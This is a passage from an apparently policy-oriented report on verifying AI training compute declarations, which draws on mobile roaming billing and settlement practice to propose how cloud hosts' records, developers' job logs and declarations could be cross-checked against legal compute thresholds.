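Hosts could therefore fill in much of the record from data they already produce. The separate entry for the host is especially useful for resold capacity, because the company that sends the invoice may not own the chips. Capacity reservations are also useful, although "used" is a billing status there and does not mean that the chips were running computations. If a customer starts 5,000 machines and leaves them idle, the bill can look the same as one for a training run.

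Version 1.4 also makes the data easier to audit. Alpay and Cowsert (2026) explain in *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* that customers previously had no standard way to know how a host would report corrections, or whether an export contained every column they needed. The new version sets rules for both and adds a dataset that links usage to individual invoice lines. A host might have a good reason to lower March's total in May, but a verifier needs to see that the number changed.

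However, a host's export can differ considerably from the standard. The FOCUS steering committee approved version 1.4 on 4 June 2026, and software for testing exports against it was due later that year. *FOCUS fields*, the column guide from Nebius, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, refers to version 1.2. Microsoft released its version 1.2 export as a preview because the export did not yet fill in a few required fields. Version 1.3 added the option for hosts to indicate how complete and recent their data is, according to the FinOps Foundation's *Introducing FOCUS 1.3* (2025). An older export may therefore have nothing that works like a TAP sequence number.

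The test software is useful for confirming that a column is present and has the right format, but, like the checks on a TAP file, it cannot show that a customer really used 120,000 chip-hours.

Adding the missing fields would be fairly easy in principle, since FOCUS lets hosts create their own columns with names that begin with "x_". A host could add active chip-hours without waiting for a new version of the standard, and a regulator could specify the column's name and definition so that every host used the same ones. Getting the fields into the standard may take longer, because its design rules require every column to help customers answer a question about their costs, and few customers need a signed statement of their own reasons for renting chips.

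Billing for AI is also still changing. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) reports that companies are struggling to apply consistent financial controls to AI chips and tokens because existing billing systems were not designed for them. Alpay and Cowsert expect version 1.5 to cover the costs of serving models, and later versions to cover data centres. Covering data centres could matter a great deal for compute declarations, because a developer that owns its chips gets no cloud bill for them but might still produce a FOCUS record for its own accountants.

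### Models sold through a host

Besides renting chips from hosts, as described so far, developers sell access to finished models through the hosts' own marketplaces. The host runs the model on its own chips and counts the tokens, the pieces of text the model reads and writes. It then bills the customer and pays the developer a share.

A home network pays the visited network for recorded usage, so it risks overpaying if the visited network counts too much. By contrast, a developer selling through a host is paid a share that depends on the host's count, and risks being underpaid if the host counts too little. The customers risk paying for tokens they never used.

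*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned that amount in the first half of 2026 from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and that both Amazon and Google resell those models. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic can record everything a customer pays through a cloud company as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only the part it keeps for some partner sales. Either way, if the cloud company counted 5% too few tokens and charged accordingly, the developer's reported revenue from those sales would also be 5% too low.

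Developers can see little of how customers use their models when another company hosts them. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that only its own staff operate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the developer has no access to those accounts, the service's logs, or the text that customers send and receive. This protects customers' privacy but leaves the developer without its own count of usage. The developer is like a home network under local breakout, except that it is owed a payment.

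Certain models are an exception. Under AWS's data retention rules, customers can use them only by choosing a setting that lets Bedrock keep their data and share it with the model's developer. A developer that received all the text could recount the tokens. But AWS presents the setting in connection with detecting abuse, and the amount shared depends on the developer's requirements, so the shared data may not cover every request.

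Companies selling through the AWS marketplace get mostly financial information. AWS offers them dashboards for billed revenue, payments, taxes, agreements and usage. Its seller reports include the customer's account number, the offer, the gross amount and Amazon's fee. Usage can take several days to appear, and AWS directs sellers to the billed revenue for authoritative figures. In January 2026, AWS began to show sellers which amounts it had invoiced, collected from customers and paid out. Before that, sellers on monthly payments could wait up to 30 days to learn whether a customer had paid. These are the standard reports, and a developer as large as Anthropic may well have negotiated better ones.

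A seller can use the reports to check Amazon's arithmetic, for example whether the fee is the agreed percentage of the gross amount, but not to check the number of tokens behind that amount. If the host missed one request in 20 when counting, the dashboards could all still match.

For some other products on the AWS marketplace, the seller's own software reports usage to Amazon, which bills the customer. Under the rules in AWS's *MeterUsage*, this software generally reports once an hour, and nobody can change a recorded value. Sending the same report twice returns the original record's number, so a connection fault does not cause a double charge. A model could report its own tokens in a similar way, although the host would still control the machines running the reporting software.

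Without such software, a developer could test the count by buying from the host through an ordinary customer account. It would send text with a known number of tokens, then check that its seller report showed the right amount under that account number. An auditor could also ask a sample of real customers for their bills. If those bills added up to more than the host had reported to the developer, the host would have to explain the difference.

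A verifier interested in computing needs different information, because token counts determine how much the developer earns but do not show how many chips the host used to produce the tokens. In April 2026, AWS began measuring how much of its computing services customers consume through certain machine-learning products and showing the figures to the companies that sell those products, which is closer to what such a verifier needs. The announcement covers products that run on rented machines and on SageMaker, another of Amazon's AI services, and presents the figures as a way for sellers to understand their effect on Amazon's revenue.

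For a model on a service like Bedrock, the host would have to write the compute record, since the developer does not know which chips ran its model or for how long. The host would enter its own code as the customer and add a field for the model's owner. It would also list the model's version, the tokens read, the tokens written and the chip-hours used. The verifier could then track tokens per chip-hour over time. A sudden fall might only mean longer prompts or fewer customers at night, but it could also mean the host was undercounting tokens or using some of the chips for something else.

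## Turning billed chip-hours into a count of operations

Once two mobile operators agree on how much data a traveller used, they can calculate the charge by multiplying that amount by the agreed rate. Cloud hosts, however, charge for chip-hours, while legal thresholds count operations, and the number of operations in a chip-hour depends on how fast the chip was working. A verifier may therefore be unable to tell whether a training run crossed a threshold, even if the host and developer agree on every chip-hour.

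The conversion needs four numbers:

operations = chips × active seconds per chip × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform, according to its data sheet. Utilisation is the average share of that speed the chip achieved. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The formula also appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act. Under the act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked American order. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.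 What's going to change?* (2026).

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days and keeps them active throughout. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

5,000 × 60 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours

7.2 million × 3,600 = 2.59 × 10^10 chip-seconds

2.59 × 10^10 × 989 trillion = 2.56 × 10^25 operations at full speed

Chips never train a model at full speed, so the answer depends on utilisation:

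| Utilisation | Operations in 7.2 million chip-hours | Chip-hours needed for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^24 | 14.0 million |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 million |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^25 | 6.2 million |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^25 | 4.7 million |
| 100% | 2.56 × 10^25 | 2.8 million |

The same invoice is below the EU threshold at 35% utilisation and above it at 45%, with the crossing at about 39%. A bill also sets an upper limit on the number of operations. As the last row shows, a customer with fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours cannot have reached 10^25 operations at this peak speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely on a similar limit when they suggest that a data centre could show it had too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run.

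A regulator could fix one utilisation rate for all developers, much as AT&T Wireless and its partner agreed to count a set number of kilobytes as a minute. At 50%, the rate the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, the 7.2 million chip-hours would count as 1.28 × 10^25 operations, and anyone with the bill could check the calculation. But a threshold of 10^25 operations would then in effect be a limit on chip-hours. An inefficient developer could exceed that limit without performing 10^25 operations. If a developer ran at 60%, the count would omit a sixth of its operations.

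### What a utilisation figure includes

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for other calculations to finish, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. The study gives 20% to 60% of peak speed as the typical range for training language models, but its source for that range dates from 2022. The 34% in Heim and colleagues' estimate and the Commission's 50% are assumptions rather than measurements.

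Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At full speed, those chips would have needed 27 days. Large training runs usually last two to four months. If this one did, and all the chips ran throughout, average utilisation was roughly between 22% and 45%. Breakdowns probably explain little of the shortfall. A chip failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but these failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

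A verifier also has to know which hours a utilisation figure covers. If the chips in the example were idle for 10% of the 60 days and ran at 40% of their peak speed the rest of the time, they performed about 9.2 × 10^24 operations. A verifier who applied the 40% to all 7.2 million reserved chip-hours would get 1.03 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the run had crossed the threshold. The column for active chip-hours in the daily record would prevent this mistake.

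Peak speed can cause an even larger error, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits typically doubles a chip's speed, and the European Commission counts operations equally at any precision. At 35% of the 8-bit peak, the 5,000 chips would perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations instead of 9.0 × 10^24. The invoice would be identical, because the host rents out the same chips either way. Some runs mix formats or change them partway through. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, although this may overstate the total.

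### Calculations done twice

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model processes some text, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results, called activations, from the forward pass. A developer can store activations in the chip's scarce memory or discard them and recalculate them when needed, as PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) explains.

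For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Repeating the whole forward pass adds another two, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter instead of six. Many developers will repeat less than this. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a guide for users of its training software, recommends recomputing selected activations first and all of them only if memory is still short.

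Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the six necessary operations, while hardware utilisation counts all eight. If model utilisation in the example is 35% and the developer repeats every forward pass, hardware utilisation is about 47%. The chips then perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 7.2 million chip-hours, of which 9.0 × 10^24 are necessary. If the host and the developer use different measures, they could put the run on opposite sides of the threshold without either making a mistake.

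A verifier should check that recomputation could account for the whole gap between declared and measured operations before accepting it as the explanation. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 operations, but chip readings suggest 1.5 × 10^25, and the developer attributes the difference to recomputation. Repeating each forward pass once would raise the total only to 1.33 × 10^25. The developer would still have to explain about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, perhaps by showing that it repeated some steps more than once or redid work after crashes.

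The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of the total. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to track what a model can do, since repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make the model more capable. But the host's readings include recomputation, which makes them harder to compare with the declaration. Asking developers for totals with and without recomputation would mostly solve this. The verifier could compare the larger total with the host's readings and apply the threshold to the smaller one.

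Developers can also save memory without repeating any operations, by moving activations to the main processor's memory. In PyTorch's tests on Llama 3, this cut peak memory use by up to 33% but reduced training speed by 20%. At that speed, the same training would take 25% longer, and the bill would rise by the same proportion with no change in the number of operations. A verifier therefore cannot assume that extra chip-hours mean extra computing.

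### Counting from the model's design

The developer can also estimate the total without looking at the chips. For most language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six counts two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9.0 × 10^24 operations, which matches the 35% row in the table above. The developer can do this calculation before training starts.

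The formula ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of 6–7%. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those.

Comparing the design-based total with the hardware-based one may not be an independent check. Developers can calculate model utilisation from the tokens processed per second and the operations each token should take. If they do, multiplying utilisation by the chips' capacity only gives back the design-based total. Suppose the developer in the example understated its parameters by a third. Its utilisation figure would also fall by a third, from 35% to about 23%, and both methods would give the same wrong total. For an independent check,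 the verifier needs a utilisation figure from the chips' own activity readings.

One of the European Commission's examples shows how far off an assumed utilisation rate can be. The Commission takes a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training, assumes 50% utilisation, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the design formula, the model would have had to process about 110 trillion tokens to use that many operations. The most that any other language model on the Commission's list processed was 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, this model would have needed only 2.2 × 10^23 operations, and utilisation would have been about 16%. The number of chip-hours alone can't show whether the chips really were that inefficient or the 370,000 hours included other work.

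Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design, for models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In an earlier study they cite, the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both totals and would apply the threshold to the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This reduces the effect of an error in either total, but it also gives developers a reason to underestimate. A developer with totals of 1.2 × 10^25 from the hardware and 8 × 10^24 from the design would have a mean of 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25.

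They also suggest treating an implausibly large gap, for example more than a factor of ten, as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. This test would catch a grossly false declaration but is far too loose for a run near the threshold. For such a run, the verifier would learn more by asking the developer to explain the gap than by averaging it out.

If regulators have to choose one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based one. It is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design or the size of its dataset. Hosts could also help confirm the inputs. The method's weakness is that it counts everything the chips did. If the rules exclude some kinds of work, only the developer can separate that work from the total, unless the developer runs it on different chips.

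### What belongs in the total

Neither method specifies which work to include. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that money and energy have common accounting standards, while computing has no generally accepted one. The FOCUS billing standard doesn't provide one, because it has no column for operations.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such a standard. Developers should count all the money and computing they use to develop the final system, except for open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. They may use reasonable estimates, but they must itemise and justify them in a report that others can audit. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and computing, and regularly update the thresholds and the accounting standards.

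The Commission also starts from the broad rule that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows more exceptions.

| Work | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and ordinary fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Recomputing activations | Count | Need not count |
| Failed experiments | Count | Need not count if they only taught the staff something |
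| Writing private synthetic data | Count | Count, including discarded samples |
| Training a teacher model | Count | Need not count |
| Testing for national security risks | Exclude | Need not count |
| Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests | Exclude, with a justification | Count |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, usually adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning took about 1% as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B's main training. The two approaches differ over fine-tuning for safety, which Casper and colleagues don't want to discourage. The Commission counts any computing that directly changes the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues warn against a safety exemption because techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable too.

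Failed runs can make a much larger difference. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^24 operations, then completes a second run of 8 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would count both runs, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidance, the developer could leave out the first run if it only taught the staff how to do better, but both would count if the second run started from the first run's parameters. The bill would be the same either way, so the verifier would have to find out where the second run's starting parameters came from.

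Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generation uses only forward passes, so it takes 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the trillion tokens kept takes another 6 × 10^23. More than 90% of the computing goes into generating the data, which could look like ordinary serving to a host. A declaration that covered only jobs labelled "training" would omit that share.

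The European Commission counts all 8 × 10^24 operations, including those spent on the discarded tokens, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer could apparently remove these operations from its total by publishing the dataset. Casper and colleagues would limit this by counting open resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave out synthetic data, even if private, because a developer can reuse it for other models. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose introductory text includes synthetic data generation in the count.

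In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. The attempts can take far more computing than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game of Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in training and about 10^11 to learn from it. A formula that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the work. Erben and colleagues would include the attempts because the moves depended on what the program had learned so far. The Commission doesn't list attempts separately, but its general rule seems to cover them. Language models have mostly used a smaller share of their computing for attempts. For DeepSeek-R1, all the stages after the main training run took about 20% of the computing.

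Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If a teacher took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and its student took 5 × 10^24, Casper and colleagues would count 3.5 × 10^25 for the student. The Commission would count the 5 × 10^24, plus the operations the teacher used to generate any private data. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek's V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 was partly distilled.

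They had praised the Commission's consultation draft for counting teacher models, but the final guidance dropped the requirement. One reasonable argument for leaving teachers out is that each can help to train many students, and nobody has a good way to divide its compute among them. But the exception lets a developer produce a highly capable model with a low official total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also treats distillation as a loophole.

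### How much error the Commission allows

The European Commission lets developers choose their own method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the reported number and document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 operations is therefore within the margin even if the true total is as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Both counts for the 7.2 million chip-hours fall within that margin. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves open whether the run crossed the threshold.

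The margin is far wider than the 0.6% that rounding added to the sample roaming bill, partly because a developer may have to estimate the total before training has finished. After the run, when the developer has its logs, a verifier could reasonably ask for a narrower margin. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the rules on what to count, and better measurement can't reduce that part.

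### What the host can know

According to Heim and colleagues, a host can estimate a customer's total operations in two ways. It can multiply the billed hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation, which needs only billing data. Or it can combine readings of how busy each chip's cores were, which is more precise but requires monitoring that only some hosts do. Erben and colleagues note, however, that current tools can't measure each program's utilisation separately when two programs share a chip.

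| Fact | Host | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours reserved | Yes | Yes |
| Hours active | If it monitors the chips | Yes |
| Hardware utilisation | Roughly, if it monitors the chips | Yes |
| Number format | No | Yes |
| Model utilisation and amount of recomputation | No | Yes |
| Parameters and training tokens | No | Yes |
| Whether an abandoned run contributed to the final model | No | Yes |
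| Work done at other hosts | No | Yes |
| Computing behind text bought from another company's model | Only if it runs that model | Only as an estimate |

If the two companies signed separately for their parts of the record, the host could report chips, hours and at most a rough figure for hardware utilisation. The developer would have to supply the rest, including every fact that determines which operations count. Unlike the two traffic logs in home-routed roaming, these accounts barely overlap, so a mistake in the developer's part may not conflict with anything in the host's records.

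The last row is an exception because even the developer may not know the number of operations. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model sees the number of tokens and the price, but usually not the number of operations used to produce the text. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate that number from the market price of computing. They also want a separate cost threshold, partly because an auditor can check what the developer paid even when nobody outside the other company can count the operations.

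## How records are checked, rejected and added up across hosts

A home network checks each TAP file, returns whatever is wrong and pays for the rest. A verifier could treat compute records in much the same way, although it would have three accounts of the same work to compare instead of two. It would also have to add up a developer's use across several hosts, because a legal threshold applies to the total, which no single host can see.

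### Rejecting and correcting records

The billing standard classifies errors by how much of a file they affect. Oracle's *Implementing Roaming* (2026), the current manual for its billing software, describes two rounds of checks. The first looks for fatal errors, such as a missing block of required data, and a single one is enough to reject the whole file. The second looks for severe errors in individual entries, such as a missing field. The home network sends back only the faulty entries and processes the others normally.

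A charge that breaks the roaming agreement is also a severe error. For example, Epic's wholesale price for data in the EU falls from €1.10 to €1.00 per gigabyte on 1 January 2027. If its billing system still used the old price, ten gigabytes used on 2 January would appear in the TAP file at €11 instead of €10. The home network could recalculate the charge, reject that entry and still accept the entries from December.

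The severity of an error also seems to depend on who would lose money. In an older Oracle manual, an exchange rate below the expected one is a fatal error if any charge relies on it, but a rate above it only produces a warning. Presumably a low rate would make the home network overpay. A compute verifier would worry more about totals that are too low than too high, since a developer close to a threshold benefits from a low total.

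The home network returns rejected files and entries in a RAP file, with a code for each error. Tutorialspoint's online course *Telecom Billing* explains that by returning them, the home network declines to pay for them. The visited network corrects the mistakes and resends the records with the number of the RAP file in which they were returned. If a corrected entry lacks that number, the home network can reject it again, because it cannot easily tell a correction from a duplicate.

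Records also have to arrive on time, and a visited network that misses the 30-day limit for charging bears the loss. Vodafone's *Summary of Terms and Conditions of Direct Access Agreement*, which covers its Romanian network, provides for daily files. If the electronic link fails, CD-ROMs go out by courier within ten days of the cut-off.

Oracle's software repeats its seven-day notice about missing files every week, but only for partners that have already sent at least one file. A verifier that copied this rule would notice when a host stopped reporting but would miss a host that had never reported.

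### Clearing houses and payment

Each day a visited network has to send a separate package of records to every partner whose customers used it, and a network in a popular holiday destination can produce millions of records a month. Most operators hire a data clearing house, which takes all their records and deals with the partners. A financial clearing house handles the money. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M. 4662* (2007), a decision on a takeover in the clearing business, found that 32 of 38 operators had outsourced data clearing completely and only one did it in-house. Operators more often did their own financial clearing.

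An operator can use different companies for data clearing and financial clearing. The data clearing house then has to give the financial clearing house details of all processed and resubmitted records, and answer its questions when something looks wrong. Some operators told the European Commission that they liked this arrangement because they could check one supplier against the other. But both suppliers work from the operators' records, so neither would notice if a meter had counted wrongly from the start.

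Operators have had few clearing houses to choose from. In 2007 three companies competed for data clearing in Europe. By 2013 one of the two largest, Syniverse, was buying the other, Mach. The European Commission made Mach sell its European data clearing business to prevent what it called "virtual monopoly market shares", Mobile World Live reported. A clearing house for compute might well become a near-monopoly too, because a verifier would benefit most if every host reported to the same one.

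Two operators usually owe each other money, so they can pay just the difference. If a Romanian network owes a Greek one €100,000 for June and the Greek network owes it €80,000, a single payment of €20,000 settles both debts. Under the Vodafone terms, each company sends its invoice within 12 days of the end of the billing period, and payment is due within 45 days of the same date. A company that invoices late still has to pay the other's invoice promptly and in full.

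The payer has 14 days to dispute an invoice, and the two companies then have 30 days to agree. If the disputed amount is at least 5% of the invoice, the payer can withhold it in the meantime. On an invoice of €200,000, the payer could withhold a disputed €12,000 but would have to pay a disputed €8,000 and recover it later with interest.

Under T-Mobile Czech Republic's *Direct Wholesale Roaming Access Agreement*, the company issues a credit note for errors once it owes its partner 50 SDR (the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit), or about €60. It settles smaller amounts at least once a year.

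A verifier could copy the yearly settlement but should avoid netting. If one host overstates a developer's use by 100,000 chip-hours and another understates it by the same amount, the total will still be correct, and a verifier that checks only the total will miss both errors.

### The four-hour deadline

A thief with a stolen SIM can run up charges until the home network notices, and a daily TAP file may arrive too late to prevent much of the loss. GSMA therefore recommended that its 700 member operators adopt near-real-time roaming data exchange (NRTRDE) by 1 October 2008. NRTRDE cut the time for exchanging call records from 36 hours after a call to four hours or less. The home network may then be able to block the SIM sooner, and it still receives the TAP file for billing.

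The home network normally bears the loss from a stolen SIM, because it owes the visited network for the calls even if no customer pays for them. The loss can shift to the visited network if that network broke GSMA's fraud rules. Under the Vodafone terms, a home network that expects such a loss must report it within 24 hours. To claim the money back, it submits records of the fraudulent calls, along with the NRTRDE files and the reports on their delivery, which help establish what arrived and when. A visited network that missed the deadline for delivering those files can therefore be left paying for the calls. T-Mobile Czech Republic's contract similarly makes a company liable for charges that result from breaking the binding fraud rules.

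Partners without NRTRDE can rely on high-usage reports. According to Oracle's *Roaming Manager Reports*, the home network sets a limit, and the visited network monitors each traveller and sends a report when someone exceeds it. Compute hosts could similarly send full records every month but alert the verifier within a day when a customer's linked chips or total chip-hours passed a set level. A four-hour deadline would be unnecessarily fast for a training run that lasts weeks, but a report that arrives after the run has finished is too late if the law requires any precautions during training.

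A late compute record doesn't cost anyone money, so a regulator would have to create a penalty. It could adopt the 30-day rule and forbid hosts to charge for chip-hours they hadn't reported in time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a host that failed to report one day's use of 5,000 chips would lose $240,000. The rule would work only if the developer refused to pay for the unreported chip-hours, and a developer that also wanted to hide the use might pay anyway.

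### Two meters on the same traffic

Most of the checks described so far test only whether a TAP file is complete, consistent and correctly priced. A file can pass all of them and still overstate how much data a traveller used. The home network needs its own measurement of that usage to find this error.

Home routing gives the home network its own count of the traffic, because its gateway logs the data at its end of the tunnel. The two networks' counts may differ slightly, for example because some data gets lost on the way or the two systems close a session at different moments. But if the visited network reports 150 megabytes and the gateway recorded 100, the home network has good grounds for a dispute. The companies have opposite interests in the result, so two counts that agree are fairly strong evidence of the actual usage.

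With local breakout, which bypasses that gateway, the home network can still check the price, dates and arithmetic, but it has to accept the quantity the visited network reports. Voice calls on older networks could also be hard to check. A report on robocalls by the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2024), assumes that the visited network controls call delivery on 2G and 3G, while the home network controls it on 4G and 5G.

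Once the home network has its own count, it no longer needs the visited network to itemise every session. GSMA's optional alternative to TAP is Billing and Charging Evolution (BCE). GSMA's *Billing and Charging Evolution* describes TAP as too complex and rigid for 5G and connected devices, though GSMA expects it to remain in use. Suppose 100,000 electricity meters with foreign SIMs each connect once a day. TAP would require three million entries a month for sessions worth almost nothing. Under BCE, the two operators could agree on a monthly total or a fixed price per device.

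The visited network turns the same raw records into detailed data records, adds those up in a usage report, applies the agreed prices in a billing statement and issues a charging document to request payment. The home network checks the usage report and the billing statement against its own records for the same period and can dispute either. If the totals differ, the detailed records can show which days or devices account for the difference.

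BCE suits operators that use home routing. An operator that relied on local breakout and received only a monthly total would know even less than it does with TAP, because it could not check individual sessions for wrong dates or prices. A verifier that received only monthly totals from a host would have the same problem. The totals would be convenient, but the verifier would also need either a second count or access to the details behind them.

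### Three accounts of a training run

In computing, the second count can come from the developer's job log. The software that runs a training job normally records when the job started, how many chips it used, when it failed and when it resumed. The host keeps its own record of the same chips, and the verifier can compare both records with the compute declaration.

This is weaker than a separate gateway because the developer's software runs on the host's machines, so the host could in principle interfere with it. The developer would probably notice if the logged hours did not match the training's progress. The log is also useless as a check if the developer copies it from the host's dashboard, because the verifier would then be comparing the host's numbers with themselves.

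In this example, the 4,000-chip training run from the earlier daily record continues through all 30 days of June. The numbers are again invented.

| Account of run A in June | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Host record, reserved | 2,880,000 |
| Host record, active | 2,736,000 |
| Developer's job log | 2,722,400 |
| Compute declaration | 2,450,000 |

The host's active hours exceed the developer's log by 13,600, or 0.5%. One innocent explanation is that the run restarted 17 times and the chips spent 12 minutes loading the model each time before the log resumed:

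17 × 0.2 hours × 4,000 chips = 13,600 chip-hours

The verifier can confirm this from the restart times in both records.

The declaration is 272,400 chip-hours below the log, a gap of 10%. Both companies agree that the chips were working, so better metering would not explain the gap. Suppose the log shows that the developer spent three days on an attempt it later abandoned, and the developer left those days out of its declaration. Whether the European Commission's guidance allowed the omission would depend on whether the final model started from the attempt's results.

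The verifier should make this comparison in chip-hours, before any conversion to operations, because the utilisation rate used in the conversion may be uncertain by much more than 10%. A verifier that compared only operations and allowed the Commission's 30% margin would not have asked about the three missing days.

Other differences would call for other questions:

| Difference | Possible innocent cause | What the verifier could ask for |
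|---|---|---|
| Host record far above the log | The developer left machines running without a job | Chip activity and power readings for those hours |
| Log above the host record | The log includes work at another host | The host and site for each job |
| Same total, different days | The companies use different time zones | Start and end times in one time zone |
| Log above the declaration | The developer excluded some work | The reason for each exclusion |
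| Declaration above both | The developer declared reserved instead of active hours | The calculation behind the declaration |

As in BCE, the two companies could send monthly totals and keep the details until the verifier needed them. To prevent either from rewriting its details later, each could send the verifier a daily fingerprint of its file, a short code calculated from the contents. If a company changed its file afterwards, the code would not match. The verifier could learn nothing about the developer's work from the fingerprint, and if each company sent its fingerprint before seeing the other's file, neither could adjust its figures to match the other's.

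### Tolerances and disputes

Different fields in the record need different tolerances. The number and type of chips should match exactly. Reserved hours should differ only by the rounding in the contract. For active hours, a tolerance of 1% might be reasonable at first, and the verifier could adjust it after seeing how much the figures differ in reference jobs. In the June example, 1% would be about 27,400 chip-hours, or 38 chips running all month.

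A percentage threshold alone would allow too large a difference in the largest runs. The Vodafone terms set it at 5%, which for a run of 10^26 operations would be 5 × 10^24, or half the EU threshold. The verifier would also need a fixed upper limit. It could carry small differences forward and review them once a year, like the credit notes in the Czech contract. Random errors should mostly cancel out over time, so a log that was 0.5% below the host's record every month would need explaining.

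For larger differences, the RAP procedure is a starting point. The verifier would return the faulty entry or the whole file with an error code, and the corrected version would refer to the rejection. A home network no longer needs the faulty record once it has received the right bill, but a verifier should keep the original so that it can notice if a developer's corrections always lower the total.

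The time limits in roaming contracts are too long for disputes over compute declarations. Under T-Mobile Czech Republic's terms, the contact persons have 30 days to resolve a dispute, and more senior staff have another 30 before either company can go to arbitration. A 60-day training run could finish before the arbitrators received the case. A week for each stage seems more suitable, at least for a run close to a threshold.

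The verifier also has no payment to withhold, but roaming contracts contain another useful remedy. Vodafone needs traffic summaries from its partner's clearing house to prepare its invoices. If the partner refuses permission to obtain them, Vodafone can issue an invoice from whatever data it has, and the partner loses the right to object to that data. The Czech contract gives a partner two weeks to answer questions about suspected misuse and treats the misuse as established if the partner doesn't answer. A verifier could use the highest plausible total until the developer produced its log, which would give a developer that wanted a lower number a reason to cooperate.

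T-Mobile Czech Republic can also audit its partner's controls against misuse, and the partner pays for the audit if the controls are inadequate. The same rule for compute would discourage developers and hosts from sending careless records, and would not charge those whose records were accurate.

### One project, several hosts

A home network receives records from every network that its customers visit, so it can easily add up their use. It also pays for that use, so a missing record usually saves it money. In computing, the developer is in this position, but the verifier needs the total.

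A developer that uses 7.2 million H100-hours at 45% utilisation performs 1.15 × 10^25 operations. If it divides the work equally among three hosts, each supplies 2.4 million chip-hours and about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Each host could then accurately report usage far below the EU threshold of 10^25, even though the developer's total exceeds it.

Splitting a single training run between distant sites is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, but dividing a project into stages is much easier. A developer could generate synthetic data at one host, do the main training at another and the reinforcement learning at a third. It could also stop a run partway, copy the saved model to another host and continue there. Developers may do this for ordinary reasons, such as price or chip availability.

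Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a procedure that could help. Their subject is American export controls, which did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026. If the US government allowed foreign cloud companies to buy advanced chips only on condition that they limited how much computing they sold to certain customers, it would need a way to check. Their answer is the compute provisioning audit, which has four steps:

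1. The host collects its cluster allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, with readings of utilisation or power where it has them.
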